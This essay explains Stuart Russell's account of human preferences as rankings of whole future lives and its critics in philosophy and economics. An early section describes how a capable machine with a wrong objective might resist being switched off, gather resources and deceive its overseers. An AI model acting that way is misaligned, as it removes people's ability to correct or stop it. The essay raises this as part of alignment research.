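# Stuart Russell's Specification of Human Preferences over Entire Future Lives

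## What Russell proposes and why he speaks of whole lives

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig, and the Bennett School's biography *Stuart Russell* also lists his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he considers how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. He proposes that such machines should serve human preferences and have no goals of their own. By a preference he means a person's ranking of possible futures, where each future covers an entire life and everything else the person cares about.

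### A machine with the wrong objective

AI researchers have mostly worked within what Russell calls the standard model, in which people write down an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. Control theory, operations research, statistics and economics use the same model. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, pointed out its weakness in 1960, after Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned to play far better than Samuel. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

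A badly stated objective does limited harm when machines are weak, because someone can switch the machine off, correct the objective and try again. This may not be possible with a highly capable machine. Being switched off would stop it from achieving its objective, so even without malice or consciousness, its best plan may well include preventing the switch-off, acquiring resources and deceiving the people in charge.

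In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell gives the example of asking a friend to fetch coffee. The speaker does not mean that the friend should kill for it, empty a bank account or walk 300 miles across a desert. The friend understands this because the request is a small part of what the speaker wants from life, "just a little local manifestation" of an "overall preference structure". A machine built on the standard model has only the request. The first reason for speaking of whole lives is therefore that any narrower objective leaves something out, and a powerful machine may sacrifice whatever its objective omits. In the book, for example, a household robot with hungry children to feed and an empty refrigerator notices the family cat, and it has information about the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value.

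Russell replaces the standard model with three principles for researchers, which he does not intend as laws for a machine to follow. The machine's sole objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and what it learns about them ultimately comes from human behaviour. This uncertainty is much of what keeps the machine under control. A person reaching for the off switch is evidence that the machine was about to do something the person would not want, so a machine whose only aim is to satisfy the person does better by letting them switch it off. In a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell describes the formal version, the assistance game, in which a human and a robot play together for a payoff that the robot must maximise but only the human knows.

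### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

That payoff is a utility function, an idea the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli introduced in the eighteenth century to explain why sensible people refuse bets that look favourable in money. Russell gives the example of a choice between $10,000,000 for certain and a 1 percent chance of $1,000,000,100. The gamble is worth $10,000,001 on average, one dollar more than the sure sum, but hardly anyone would take it. When Russell asked his graduate students what chance of a billion dollars would persuade them to give up a guaranteed ten million, they said about 50 percent. If winning nothing has utility 0 for such a student and winning the billion has utility 1, then ten million has utility 0.5, because the student values it the same as an even chance of the billion. The billion is therefore worth only twice as much to the student as the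 ten million, although it is a hundred times the money.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned this into a general result in 1944. They considered someone who chooses between lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with stated probabilities, and assumed that the person's preferences obey a few axioms. The axioms include transitivity, which means that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Monotonicity means that, of two lotteries between the same better and worse prizes, the person prefers the one with the higher chance of the better prize. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. If the preferences satisfy all the axioms, one can assign a number to every outcome so that the person always chooses the lottery with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. This assignment is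 called the person's utility function.

A person can maximise expected utility without calculating it. A cyclist without brakes does so by steering into a wall at ten miles per hour to avoid hitting another at twenty. The theorem also does not restrict what people may care about. A person who lives only to reduce the suffering of others can satisfy the axioms as well as a miser can. The outcomes may be pizzas, sums of money or complete lives, and the theorem does not settle whether the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments.

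### The two films

Russell accepts the experimental evidence that people systematically violate the axioms. He thinks they could hardly do otherwise, because their preferences extend over their whole lives and the lives of children, grandchildren and strangers, and people cannot even find the right moves on a chessboard. But he thinks it is reasonable to suppose that an adult has "roughly consistent preferences over future lives".

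Russell explains the claim with a thought experiment on page 26, in chapter 2. He imagines that you could watch two films, each describing a future life you might lead, "in sufficient detail and breadth" to amount to a virtual experience of that life. He claims that afterwards "you could say which you prefer, or express indifference". He repeats the test on page 173, in chapter 7, directly after the three principles, because it defines the word "preferences" in them.

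The test assumes that a person comparing two future lives will either prefer one or be indifferent between them. This is the completeness axiom applied to lives, and it is the part of the test that critics attack. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if some values have no common measure, there is no true utility function for Russell's machines to estimate. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reworks the assistance game without the axiom.

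Preferences in this sense cover everything a person might care about, "arbitrarily far into the future". They include the well-being of other people and animals, as far as the person cares about it, and the way a result comes about. In a note to chapter 7, Russell imagines someone who prefers A to B but cannot reach A unaided, and who would rather settle for B than get A with a machine's help. The machine should then not help, except perhaps where the person could never detect it, and Russell adds that people may have preferences about undetectable help too. Harriet, the human in many of his examples, wants to climb Everest. A robot that carried her to the summit would have misunderstood her, because it would have taken away the challenge and the joy of succeeding.

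This wide scope does not quite fit the image of a film. A virtual experience of a life ends when the life does, and it feels the same whether or not a machine has secretly helped. For the ranking to cover later generations and undetectable help, the film must show its viewer things that the person living the life would never see. Russell's word "breadth" has to include these things, and he does not explain how.

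Russell says plainly that nobody could run the test, because people never see their options in full detail and never get to sample whole futures before choosing. In many cases, he suggests, a clear preference would emerge long before the films were complete. In others, you might not know in advance which life you would prefer, even with a plot summary, but he insists that there is still an answer, "based on who you are now". He compares this to the durian, a fruit that some people find sublime and others liken to sewage. He had deliberately never tried it, so he did not know whether he would like it, even though there was already a fact about whether he would.

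Russell expects machines to learn a separate predictive model for each of the billions of people on Earth, and he rejects the idea that they should adopt a single ideal set of preferences. He notes that Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles. Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, wrote that humanity does not agree on one conception of the good life with which AI could be aligned. According to Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replied that nobody he knew in the field believed in a universal set of values to put into the machine. He referred Gardels to the passage of the book in which machines learn to predict, for each person, "which life that person would prefer".

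### Why choices are only evidence

Economists often infer preferences directly from what people choose, without anything like Russell's films. If someone is offered two pizzas, the one they take is the one they prefer. Russell accepts this method for pizza, but he thinks it fails for the choices that matter most.

His example, on page 236, is Alice, who is about to leave high school. When a careers counsellor asks whether she would rather be a librarian or a coal miner, she says she is not sure. Part of her uncertainty is about her own tastes, because she has never done either job. She can't resolve this by thinking alone and would have to try the work or find other evidence. She is also uncertain about the world, such as whether the local mine will stay open. The rest of her uncertainty comes from the limits of computation. Even if she knew her tastes and all the relevant facts, she could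 not work out how to make the best of each career, just as a Go player may be unable to tell which of two board positions is better.

Each job title therefore covers many possible lives. According to note 22 to chapter 2, Alice has to compare two probability distributions over complete futures, one for each career, assuming she acts as well as possible in each. To illustrate with numbers that are not Russell's, suppose Alice's utility is 1.0 for a fulfilling life as a librarian, 0 for a miner's life cut short, and somewhere in between for the other lives.

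| Life | Alice's utility | Odds, first case | Odds, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian, fulfilling | 1.0 | 50% | 20% |
| Librarian, dull | 0.3 | 50% | 80% |
| Miner, healthy | 0.7 | 80% | 80% |
| Miner, cut short | 0 | 20% | 20% |

The 0.7 means that Alice would be indifferent between a healthy miner's life for certain and a gamble offering a 70 percent chance of the fulfilling librarian's life and a 30 percent chance of the miner's life cut short. In the first case, the library has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 and the mine has 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56, so Alice should become a librarian. In the second case, library work has an 80 percent chance of being dull. Its expected utility drops to 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, below the mine's 0.56, so she should become a miner. Mining becomes the better choice once the chance of dullness passes about 63 percent.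 Her ranking of the four lives is the same in both cases. An observer who saw her become a miner and concluded that she prefers miners' lives would be wrong, because the life she wants most is the fulfilling librarian's.

Watching the films in pairs would let Alice rank the four lives, but the ranking does not settle the choice of career. If the healthy miner's life were worth 0.9 instead of 0.7, the ranking would stay the same, but the mine would be worth 0.72 and would beat the library even in the first case. To get numbers that measure how much better one life is than another, Alice must also compare gambles between films. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) later included such gambles in the definition, describing people's objectives, in technical language, as "our preferences among lotteries over complete futures". This makes the definition more precise without changing its substance.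 "Futures" also suits its scope better than "lives", since so much of what people care about lies outside their own life.

Russell therefore writes that choices between job titles provide indirect evidence of preferences but "are not constitutive of those preferences". Mistakes are another reason to distinguish choices from preferences. In the Future of Life Institute interview he mentions Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo. Lee wanted to win but could not calculate the winning moves. Someone who took each of his moves as a perfect expression of his wishes would have to conclude that he wanted to lose.

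If behaviour can misrepresent preferences, a sceptic could attribute almost any preferences to anyone by also assuming the right kind of incompetence. Garry Kasparov, for example, might have spent his chess career trying to lose and been very bad at it. Russell replies that such a reading makes the word "preference" meaningless. He assumes that people generally take the option they prefer when the choice is obvious, as between a lump of coal and a thousand-dollar bill, and he calls this minimal rationality. An observer can then work outwards from the obvious cases to harder ones. The assumption is plausible for coal and banknotes, but it is much less certain how far it extends to ranking whole lives, because a choice between lives is almost never obvious in this way.

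Russell still connects preferences to choice. On his account, a preference that made no difference to any choice, actual or hypothetical, would probably be meaningless (page 177). The choice between the two films is hypothetical, and he has removed ignorance and miscalculation from it.

### Inconsistent preferences and the weaker claim

Some inconsistencies might survive even the films. In Russell's example, again about pizza, you prefer plain to pineapple and sausage to plain, but you also prefer pineapple to sausage. Whichever pizza your robot offers, there is another you would rather have. No machine can satisfy circular preferences, but it can satisfy the consistent part. If you would rather have any of the three than go without, the robot can serve any one of them. The same reasoning would apply to lives. If someone's ranking of three careers were circular but they preferred all three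 to destitution, a machine could still act on that preference.

Russell also has a weaker claim to fall back on. If the aim is only to prevent intelligent machines from causing a catastrophe, he writes, people need not be able to rank every pair of lives. It is enough that adults can recognise a catastrophic future when it is described to them in great detail. This is very hard to deny, and it may be all that the argument about human survival requires. But it does little to help Alice. Apart from the miner's early death, none of her possible lives is a catastrophe, and a machine that could only distinguish catastrophes from everything else could not help her choose among the rest. Russell wants machines to help with such decisions too, so he needs the stronger claim.

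### Harsanyi's principle and Russell's later statements

Russell uses the person's own ranking as the standard because he sees no need for philosophers, much less AI researchers, to decide what is good for people. On page 220 he sides with the economist John Harsanyi, whose principle of preference autonomy makes a person's own wants and preferences the final test of what is good or bad for that person. Utilitarians judge actions by the good they do for everyone affected, and earlier utilitarians specified what that good is. Jeremy Bentham named happiness, John Stuart Mill valued intellectual pleasures far above mere sensations, and G. E. Moore looked to states of mind such as the contemplation of beauty.

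Harsanyi allowed that short-term desires may contradict a person's "deeper preferences", and he proposed ignoring the preferences of people who actively wish to harm others. The two films can be read as a way to reach these deeper preferences, since a passing desire should matter little to someone who has just watched an entire life. Russell says his first principle fits Harsanyi's theory only roughly. He also admits that the principle seems to assume a single, settled self, whereas Daniel Kahneman's experiments contrast an experiencing self with a remembering one, and people's preferences change as they live.

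Russell has not withdrawn the definition since. In his chapter on the problem of control, he repeats the three principles unchanged, though without the films, and undertakes to serve human values and needs "whatever they are". The 2022 essay restates the definition in terms of lotteries and expands the evidence a machine may learn from to include inaction, requests, permissions, artefacts and social structures as well as choices. In a July 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) still wanted machines that act in people's interests while remaining explicitly uncertain what those interests are. He offered no new account of preference there, and described the plasticity of human preferences as one of the major philosophical problems his approach still faces.

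## Whether people can rank whole future lives

Russell's definition contains three claims about people. The first is that a fully informed comparison of two future lives is possible in principle. The second is that the comparison has a definite answer, which depends on who the person is now. The third is that a machine can learn about that answer by watching what the person does. Philosophers and economists have disputed all three, often without Russell in mind.

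### What the durian shows

Russell uses the durian example, on pages 235 to 237 of *Human Compatible*, to distinguish not knowing a preference from not having one. He could have found out whether he would like the fruit by tasting it, or by comparing his DNA with that of people who love or hate it. People can also be mistaken about their preferences. Harriet might avoid durian because she is sure she would hate it, until someone slips a piece into her fruit salad and she loves it. Her robot might predict her reaction better than she can, if it detected a strong genetic predisposition to despise the flavour.

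So it is no objection to Russell that people are often unsure what they want. But choosing between two lives is harder than deciding whether one likes durian. A life can change the person who judges it, whereas a mouthful of durian leaves the eater much as before. Choosing between lives also requires weighing one good against another, which liking a flavour does not.

### Seeing a life without becoming someone else

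The two films resemble philosophers' full-information accounts of a person's good. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), considered defining a person's good as what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to them. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), defined a person's good as what a fully informed version of them would want their actual, less informed self to want. Russell is defining preferences, whereas these philosophers were defining a person's good. But he also accepts Harsanyi's view that a person's preferences are the test of what is good for them, so objections to the full-information accounts matter to him too.

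David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that some lives can be known only by living them. This is presumably why Russell asks for a virtual experience rather than a description. But experiencing one life can get in the way of experiencing another. Sobel's example is a member of an Amish community who has never known the modern alternatives. Not knowing them is part of what that life is like, so a viewer who has just watched a film about city life can't experience it in the same way. The viewer could perhaps forget each film before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubted that someone suddenly given the memories of several lives could compare them well.

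Connie Rosati raised a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). What a life is like depends on the temperament and concerns of the person living it. Suppose that Alice, the school leaver from Russell's careers example, would come to love the comradeship of the mine after ten years underground. To appreciate this, she has to take on the older miner's concerns while she watches the film of that life. But she also uses her concerns to judge the films. If she keeps her present ones, she misses much of what is good about the miner's life. If she takes on the miner's, the judge is no longer the Alice who is leaving school. She might even rank the mine or the library higher depending on which film she saw first.

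Russell's best reply is that people would often form a clear preference long before every detail had been filled in. This is surely right for many pairs of lives. Alice can rank a healthy miner's life above the same life cut short by an accident without becoming a miner, because she already understands everything that matters to the comparison. The reply is much weaker when the two lives would teach her to value different things, as happens in many of the choices people most want help with.

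One could repair the definition by counting only comparisons that have the same result regardless of the order of the films and how the viewer absorbs them. Alice's ranking would then belong to her present self, but it would probably leave some pairs of lives unranked, and Russell's test allows only a preference or indifference.

### Choosing what you cannot imagine

L. A. Paul also used the durian, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), to challenge decision theory. Russell says in note 40 that he discovered this only after writing his chapter. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if you cannot know what it is like until you have it, and personally transformative if it changes what you care about. Having a first child is often both. To choose by expected utility, a prospective parent must put a value on being a parent. Paul argues that they can't do this in the usual way,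 by imagining the outcome, because its value depends on what parenthood will be like for them, which they can't yet know.

Richard Pettigrew replies in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015) that people can treat their own utilities as one more thing they are uncertain about. You can decide whether to try durian without knowing how it will taste to you, as long as you have probabilities for how much you will like it, and other people's reactions are evidence for those. Suppose you can have either a familiar fruit, with utility 0, or a durian, with utility 10 if you love it and −4 if you hate it. If you think you have a 30 percent chance of loving it, its expected utility is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2, which is slightly better than the familiar fruit, so you should try it. If a genetic test lowers the chance to 20 percent, the expected utility falls to −1.2 and you should take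 the familiar fruit.

Russell cites Pettigrew as contradicting Paul, and adds that both overlook earlier work by Harsanyi and by Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot. Pettigrew's reply gives Russell a good answer to the objection from ignorance. Paul also worries that people who choose by statistics about others give up something important about making their own decisions. That is a serious worry about how to live and how much advice to take from a machine, but it does not show that these people have no preference. Personal transformation is a harder problem because the person's utilities differ before and after the experience, and someone has to decide how to weigh them.

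Pettigrew's method also assumes that the number a person is uncertain about exists. This assumption is reasonable for someone who hasn't tasted durian, but it may be false for someone choosing between two lives.

### Two careers and a pay rise

Suppose Alice is choosing between nursing in her home town and marine biology overseas. She has watched the films of both lives and prefers neither to the other. The hospital then raises its offer by a few hundred dollars a year. She prefers nursing with the rise to nursing without it, but she still doesn't prefer nursing with the rise to marine biology.

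If Alice had been indifferent between the two careers, the rise would have made her prefer the one that came with it, just as an extra dollar decides a choice between two equal sums of money. Philosophers call this the small improvement test. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses it to identify incommensurable options, where neither is better and the two are not equal. Alice's preferences are incomplete because she neither prefers one career nor is indifferent between them.

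No single utility function can represent Alice's preferences. She prefers neither nursing nor marine biology to the other, so the function would have to give them equal numbers. But it would also have to give nursing with the rise a higher number than nursing without it, and therefore a higher number than marine biology. Alice would then have to prefer nursing with the rise to marine biology, and she does not.

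Two utility functions together can represent Alice's preferences. In this invented example, each career has one score out of ten for closeness to family and another for intellectual interest, and Alice thinks it reasonable to give either consideration 60 percent of the weight. The pay rise adds 0.1.

| Career | Family | Interest | Total with 60% on family | Total with 60% on interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
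| Nursing | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Nursing with the rise | 8 | 4 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| Marine biology | 3 | 9 | 5.4 | 6.6 |

Both weightings rank nursing with the rise above nursing without it, so Alice prefers nursing with the rise. With a rise worth 0.1, the weightings still rank nursing and marine biology differently. A rise worth more than 1.0 would put nursing ahead on both. Wang suggests that designers could build machines with several reward models that weight the objectives differently. The machine would treat a choice as hard when the models produce different rankings.

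Russell could insist that one of Alice's two weightings is really hers and she just doesn't know which. A few philosophers think hard choices are hard only because we lack knowledge, but according to Wang most who work on the subject disagree. Their standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Even if he had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, the choice would have been hard.

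People sometimes resolve such choices by thinking about them more. Alice might deliberate for a month after the films and come to prefer nursing. But if she formed that preference by deliberating, it did not exist beforehand for a machine to predict. The weakest part of Russell's claim is therefore that the preference already exists. He supports this mainly with the durian example, which only concerns how someone will react to a taste.

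### From behaviour to preferences

Even when Alice has a preference, a machine still has to infer it. Russell accepts that behaviour can mislead, as when Lee Sedol played losing moves although he wanted to win. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that observing more behaviour does not remove this difficulty.

They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Suppose Harriet chooses tea over coffee every morning. She may like tea and choose well, like coffee but reliably choose against her preference, or care about neither and drink tea by reflex. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour, so an observer who knew everything Harriet would ever do still could not tell them apart. Any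 reward function fits her behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description, and they find that preferring simplicity doesn't help. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner turns the description of a Harriet who wants tea into one of a Harriet who wants the opposite and plans backwards, and it adds almost nothing to the program's length. The reflex description is probably shorter than the true one, which has to specify all her biases in detail. A machine that cannot rule out such descriptions also cannot limit the damage it might do. Whatever it does, there is some reward function that fits the evidence and under which it falls short of the best possible result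 by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The theorem shows that a machine cannot learn people's preferences from behaviour alone. It also needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or how they go wrong, and it can't get all of these from behaviour. Russell supplies one such assumption, minimal rationality, which is that people take the better option when the choice is obvious. This rules out a Harriet who reliably drinks what she dislikes. Because Russell makes this assumption, the theorem does not refute him.

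Russell wants researchers to understand human cognition well enough to "reverse-engineer" behaviour and recover the preferences beneath it, "to the extent that they exist". He says a software-level model of the mind would be enough, without the details of the neurons. In one example, Harriet slaps a disobedient ten-year-old and immediately regrets it. The robot should normally attribute the slap to anger and poor self-control, not to a taste for cruelty. It should also know that people rarely choose between whole lives. They pursue near-term goals within routines, so someone finishing a sentence, for example, does not consider burning down the house for the insurance. Children learn what their parents want by using their own minds as a model, but machines can't do this, so they would need a theory of human cognition.

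The plan is logically sound because, as *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) notes, anyone who knows both a person's behaviour and how that person departs from rationality can deduce the person's preferences. But it is hard to decide what counts as a departure. A model could predict everything Harriet does without showing which parts of her behaviour come from her wants and which from her errors. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people's own judgements about this are unstable. These judgements vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions, and in one experiment some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. The theorem concerns only behaviour, so brain research could add evidence, but researchers would still have to decide which brain processes count as wanting something.

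### The cake at the front of the counter

Economists face the same difficulty when people choose inconsistently. Many behavioural economists try to work out what these people would have chosen without lapses of attention, reasoning or self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a psychological shell. They argue that no psychological theory gives us reason to believe such a chooser exists.

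In one experiment, students who had to choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who received the mug and could then sell it valued it at $7.12. The difference looks irrational, but the result doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is nearer the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. He may still have no reason to rank one above the other, because nothing guarantees that there is a correct way to trade pleasure against health. Someone who has watched both of Russell's films is in much the same position.

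Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. If two companies sell identical electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake. Lee Sedol's losing move is a mistake of this kind, because the rules of Go define winning. No such independent standard exists for Alice's choice of career. Russell's method should work well where people agree on what counts as success, and much less well for ranking lives.

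Russell could say that a preference is a pattern in Joe's choices, feelings and regrets, which a good model of cognition would reveal. He would then not have to assume that Joe has a fully rational self inside him. This reply is reasonable, and it would let a machine infer that Joe wants lunch and doesn't want food poisoning. But if Joe's choices, feelings and regrets favour neither cake nor fruit, a better model of his mind will not produce a ranking of the two.

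### Should machines aim at preferences at all?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, take these problems as reasons to give machines a different target. They reject four theses:

- Human behaviour is roughly the maximisation of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to the same standard.
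- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

Much of their critique applies to cruder uses of preference than Russell's. They object to models that treat human error as random noise, as does Russell. They also object to reward functions that add up the value of separate moments, because these cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise or to live a life that makes sense as a story. A ranking of whole lives can express both wishes. They point out that when people rate chatbot answers for training, they judge how helpful the answers are, so the ratings reveal little about what they want from life. They also cite *Human Compatible* as an example of work that aims at self-regarding preferences, but this is unfair to Russell, whose definition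 includes whatever a person wants for others.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument about incomplete preferences does apply to Russell. One of their examples is a choice between lives: someone must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. They also cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete. Defenders of utility theory reply that incomplete preferences are irrational because they leave people open to exploitation. If Alice has no preference between nursing and marine biology, whether or not nursing comes with a pay rise, she might give up nursing with the rise for marine biology, then later return to nursing at the old salary, losing the rise for nothing. But she can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that rationality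 does not require complete preferences.

Russell's definition is also so broad that many different preferences can explain the same behaviour. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a utility function that values exactly that sequence above everything else explains the purchases perfectly but is useless for predicting anything else. The more a preference may depend on the whole course of a life, the more explanations of this kind fit the evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower, which would favour more plausible explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this approach, but thought it extremely difficult in practice and warned that it assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution.

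The deepest objection is that people construct preferences from their values and reasons. On this account, Alice judges the careers by concepts such as kindness, adventure and security, then tries to weigh these judgements against one another, sometimes without success, before she decides. A ranking records her decision but not her reasons, which a machine would need to predict her response to something new. Russell could include the reasons in his model of her mind and keep the ranking as the target. But if Alice weighs her judgements only when she faces a choice, watching the films would partly create the ranking it is supposed to reveal. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes this further, arguing that when people form preferences while dealing with a machine, the machine helps produce the evidence it learns from.

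Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that machines should meet standards suited to their roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose machine, they propose the standard of a good assistant. Like Russell's machines, such an assistant is uncertain about what the person wants. It respects the values behind a request and refuses to harm others. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without taking a view on which is best.

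The two approaches might be hard to tell apart in everyday use, but they differ when Alice asks for help choosing between her two careers. A machine built on Russell's definition would assume that she has an answer and try to estimate it, and the more confident it became, the more reason it would have to steer her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of machines that push people into particular careers because they are programmed to treat those careers as best. Russell could avoid this by allowing gaps in the ranking and having the machine leave the choice to Alice wherever it found a gap.

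In 2026, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* built on the critique to review 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead. Wang agrees that preference data are unreliable when choices are hard. If Alice becomes a nurse, she may have preferred nursing all along, picked it arbitrarily, or talked herself into it, and her choice alone does not show which. But Wang expects preferences to remain important, because data about them are plentiful and the alternatives give more power to experts. Role-based standards do not get rid of hard choices either. An assistant that must be both honest and kind may face a choice in which neither option is better, and its designers will have to decide what it should do then.

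## The experiencing self, the remembering self and the value of a whole life

A person might rank two lives one way while living them and another way when looking back. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described this as a conflict between two selves. The experiencing self is the person feeling pleasure or pain in each moment, and the remembering self is the same person looking back on past experiences and using those memories to choose new ones.

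In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument that would continually register how much pleasure a person was feeling. According to hedonic utilitarianism, the value of an ice cream or of an entire life to that person is the sum of the readings. But people choose by memory, and Russell's machines learn from those choices. If Harriet remembers one holiday more fondly but the meter recorded more total pleasure during another, her robot has to decide which to book again.

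### Cold water and colonoscopies

The best-known evidence that the two selves disagree comes from Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. They asked 32 male students at the University of California to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial, with the other hand, began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water gradually warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The students waited seven minutes after each trial. They then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of them (69 percent) chose the long one, even though the short one would have caused them less pain.

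Russell writes on page 239 that "the great majority" chose the longer trial. This is too strong, since the share was 69 percent in the original study and 65 percent (24 of 37) in a replication. The phrase fits only the 21 students in the original study who felt clear relief as the water warmed, 17 of whom chose the longer trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, six chose the shorter trial and five chose the longer one.

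Kahneman explained such choices by the peak-end rule, which holds that people judge a remembered episode mainly by its most intense moment and its last, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Both trials were about equally bad at their worst, but the longer one ended better.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the idea on 682 patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was less painful than the rest of the procedure. These patients later rated the whole experience 4.4 out of 10 for discomfort, against 4.9 for the others. Over the next five years or so, 53 percent of them returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 percent of the others. The difference in return rates was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the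 patients' history, their reasons for the examination and what it had found.

The trial shows that a gentler ending improves the memory of a procedure. It is weaker evidence that patients prefer more pain to less, because the two groups' procedures differed in length by only about a minute on average and their average pain was about the same.

Later research supports the neglect of duration more clearly than any special role for peaks and endings. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between people's overall judgements and the peak and end of the experience. But the average of all the moments predicted the judgements about equally well, and duration had essentially no effect.

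The peak-end rule holds less consistently in daily life. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) asked 1,889 people several times a day for four weeks how they felt, and then asked them to look back. Peaks and endings influenced these later judgements more than their share of the average would explain, but the size of the effect depended on the wording of the question, and the best or worst week mattered more than the best or worst moment. Mah and Bernstein found no peak-end effect in three experiments with small pleasures such as gifts. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research in which the effect faded within three to seven weeks, and a study of ordinary days in which the time-weighted average of people's feelings best predicted their judgements. The peak-end rule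 is therefore a poor guide to how people would judge an entire life.

### Adding up the moments

Many mathematical models in AI and economics work like Edgeworth's meter. They assume additive utility, which means that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments, possibly with later moments counting for less. Russell gives the formula in note 18 to chapter 2:

U(s₀, s₁, s₂, …) = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ)

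Here sₜ is the person's situation at time t, R is the reward for being in that situation, and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 0.9, a reward counts for 10 percent less with each step into the future. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the formula in 1937 as a convenient hypothesis.

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) illustrate the appeal of adding with a course of painful daily injections. If the difference between nine injections and seven is the pain of two injections, the total suffering is a sum. They also grant "the force of a logical principle" to the idea that more misery should make an experience worse. The case for adding is convincing for injections, which are all alike and have little to do with one another, but the worth of one day in a life may depend on the other days.

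Russell's example on page 240 is a choice between two sequences of pleasure, one steady and one with a single great moment. Different rules give different answers:

| Rule | [10, 10, 10, 10, 10] | [0, 0, 40, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 50 | 40 |
| Sum with a discount factor of 0.9 | 41.0 | 32.4 |
| Maximum | 10 | 40 |
| Average of peak and end | 10 | 20 |

Russell says, correctly, that Harriet may prefer the second sequence and that no mathematical law requires her to choose the larger sum. Her preference counts against adding up raw pleasure, but it is consistent with additive utility. If the reward for each moment is the square of its pleasure, the first sequence is worth 5 × 100 = 500 and the second is worth 1,600, so the additive formula also ranks the second higher. To refute additive utility, one needs a case where the value of a moment depends on the moments around it.

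Russell traces the formula to an assumption called stationarity. On page 24 he defines it, in effect, as the condition that when two futures begin with the same event, living through that event does not change which of them you prefer. This condition requires consistency over time, but it does not imply that utility is a sum. Suppose Harriet ranks complete lives by their best moment and never changes her mind. She meets Russell's condition because she ranks the two lives the same way before and after the shared event, but her ranking does not involve adding anything up.

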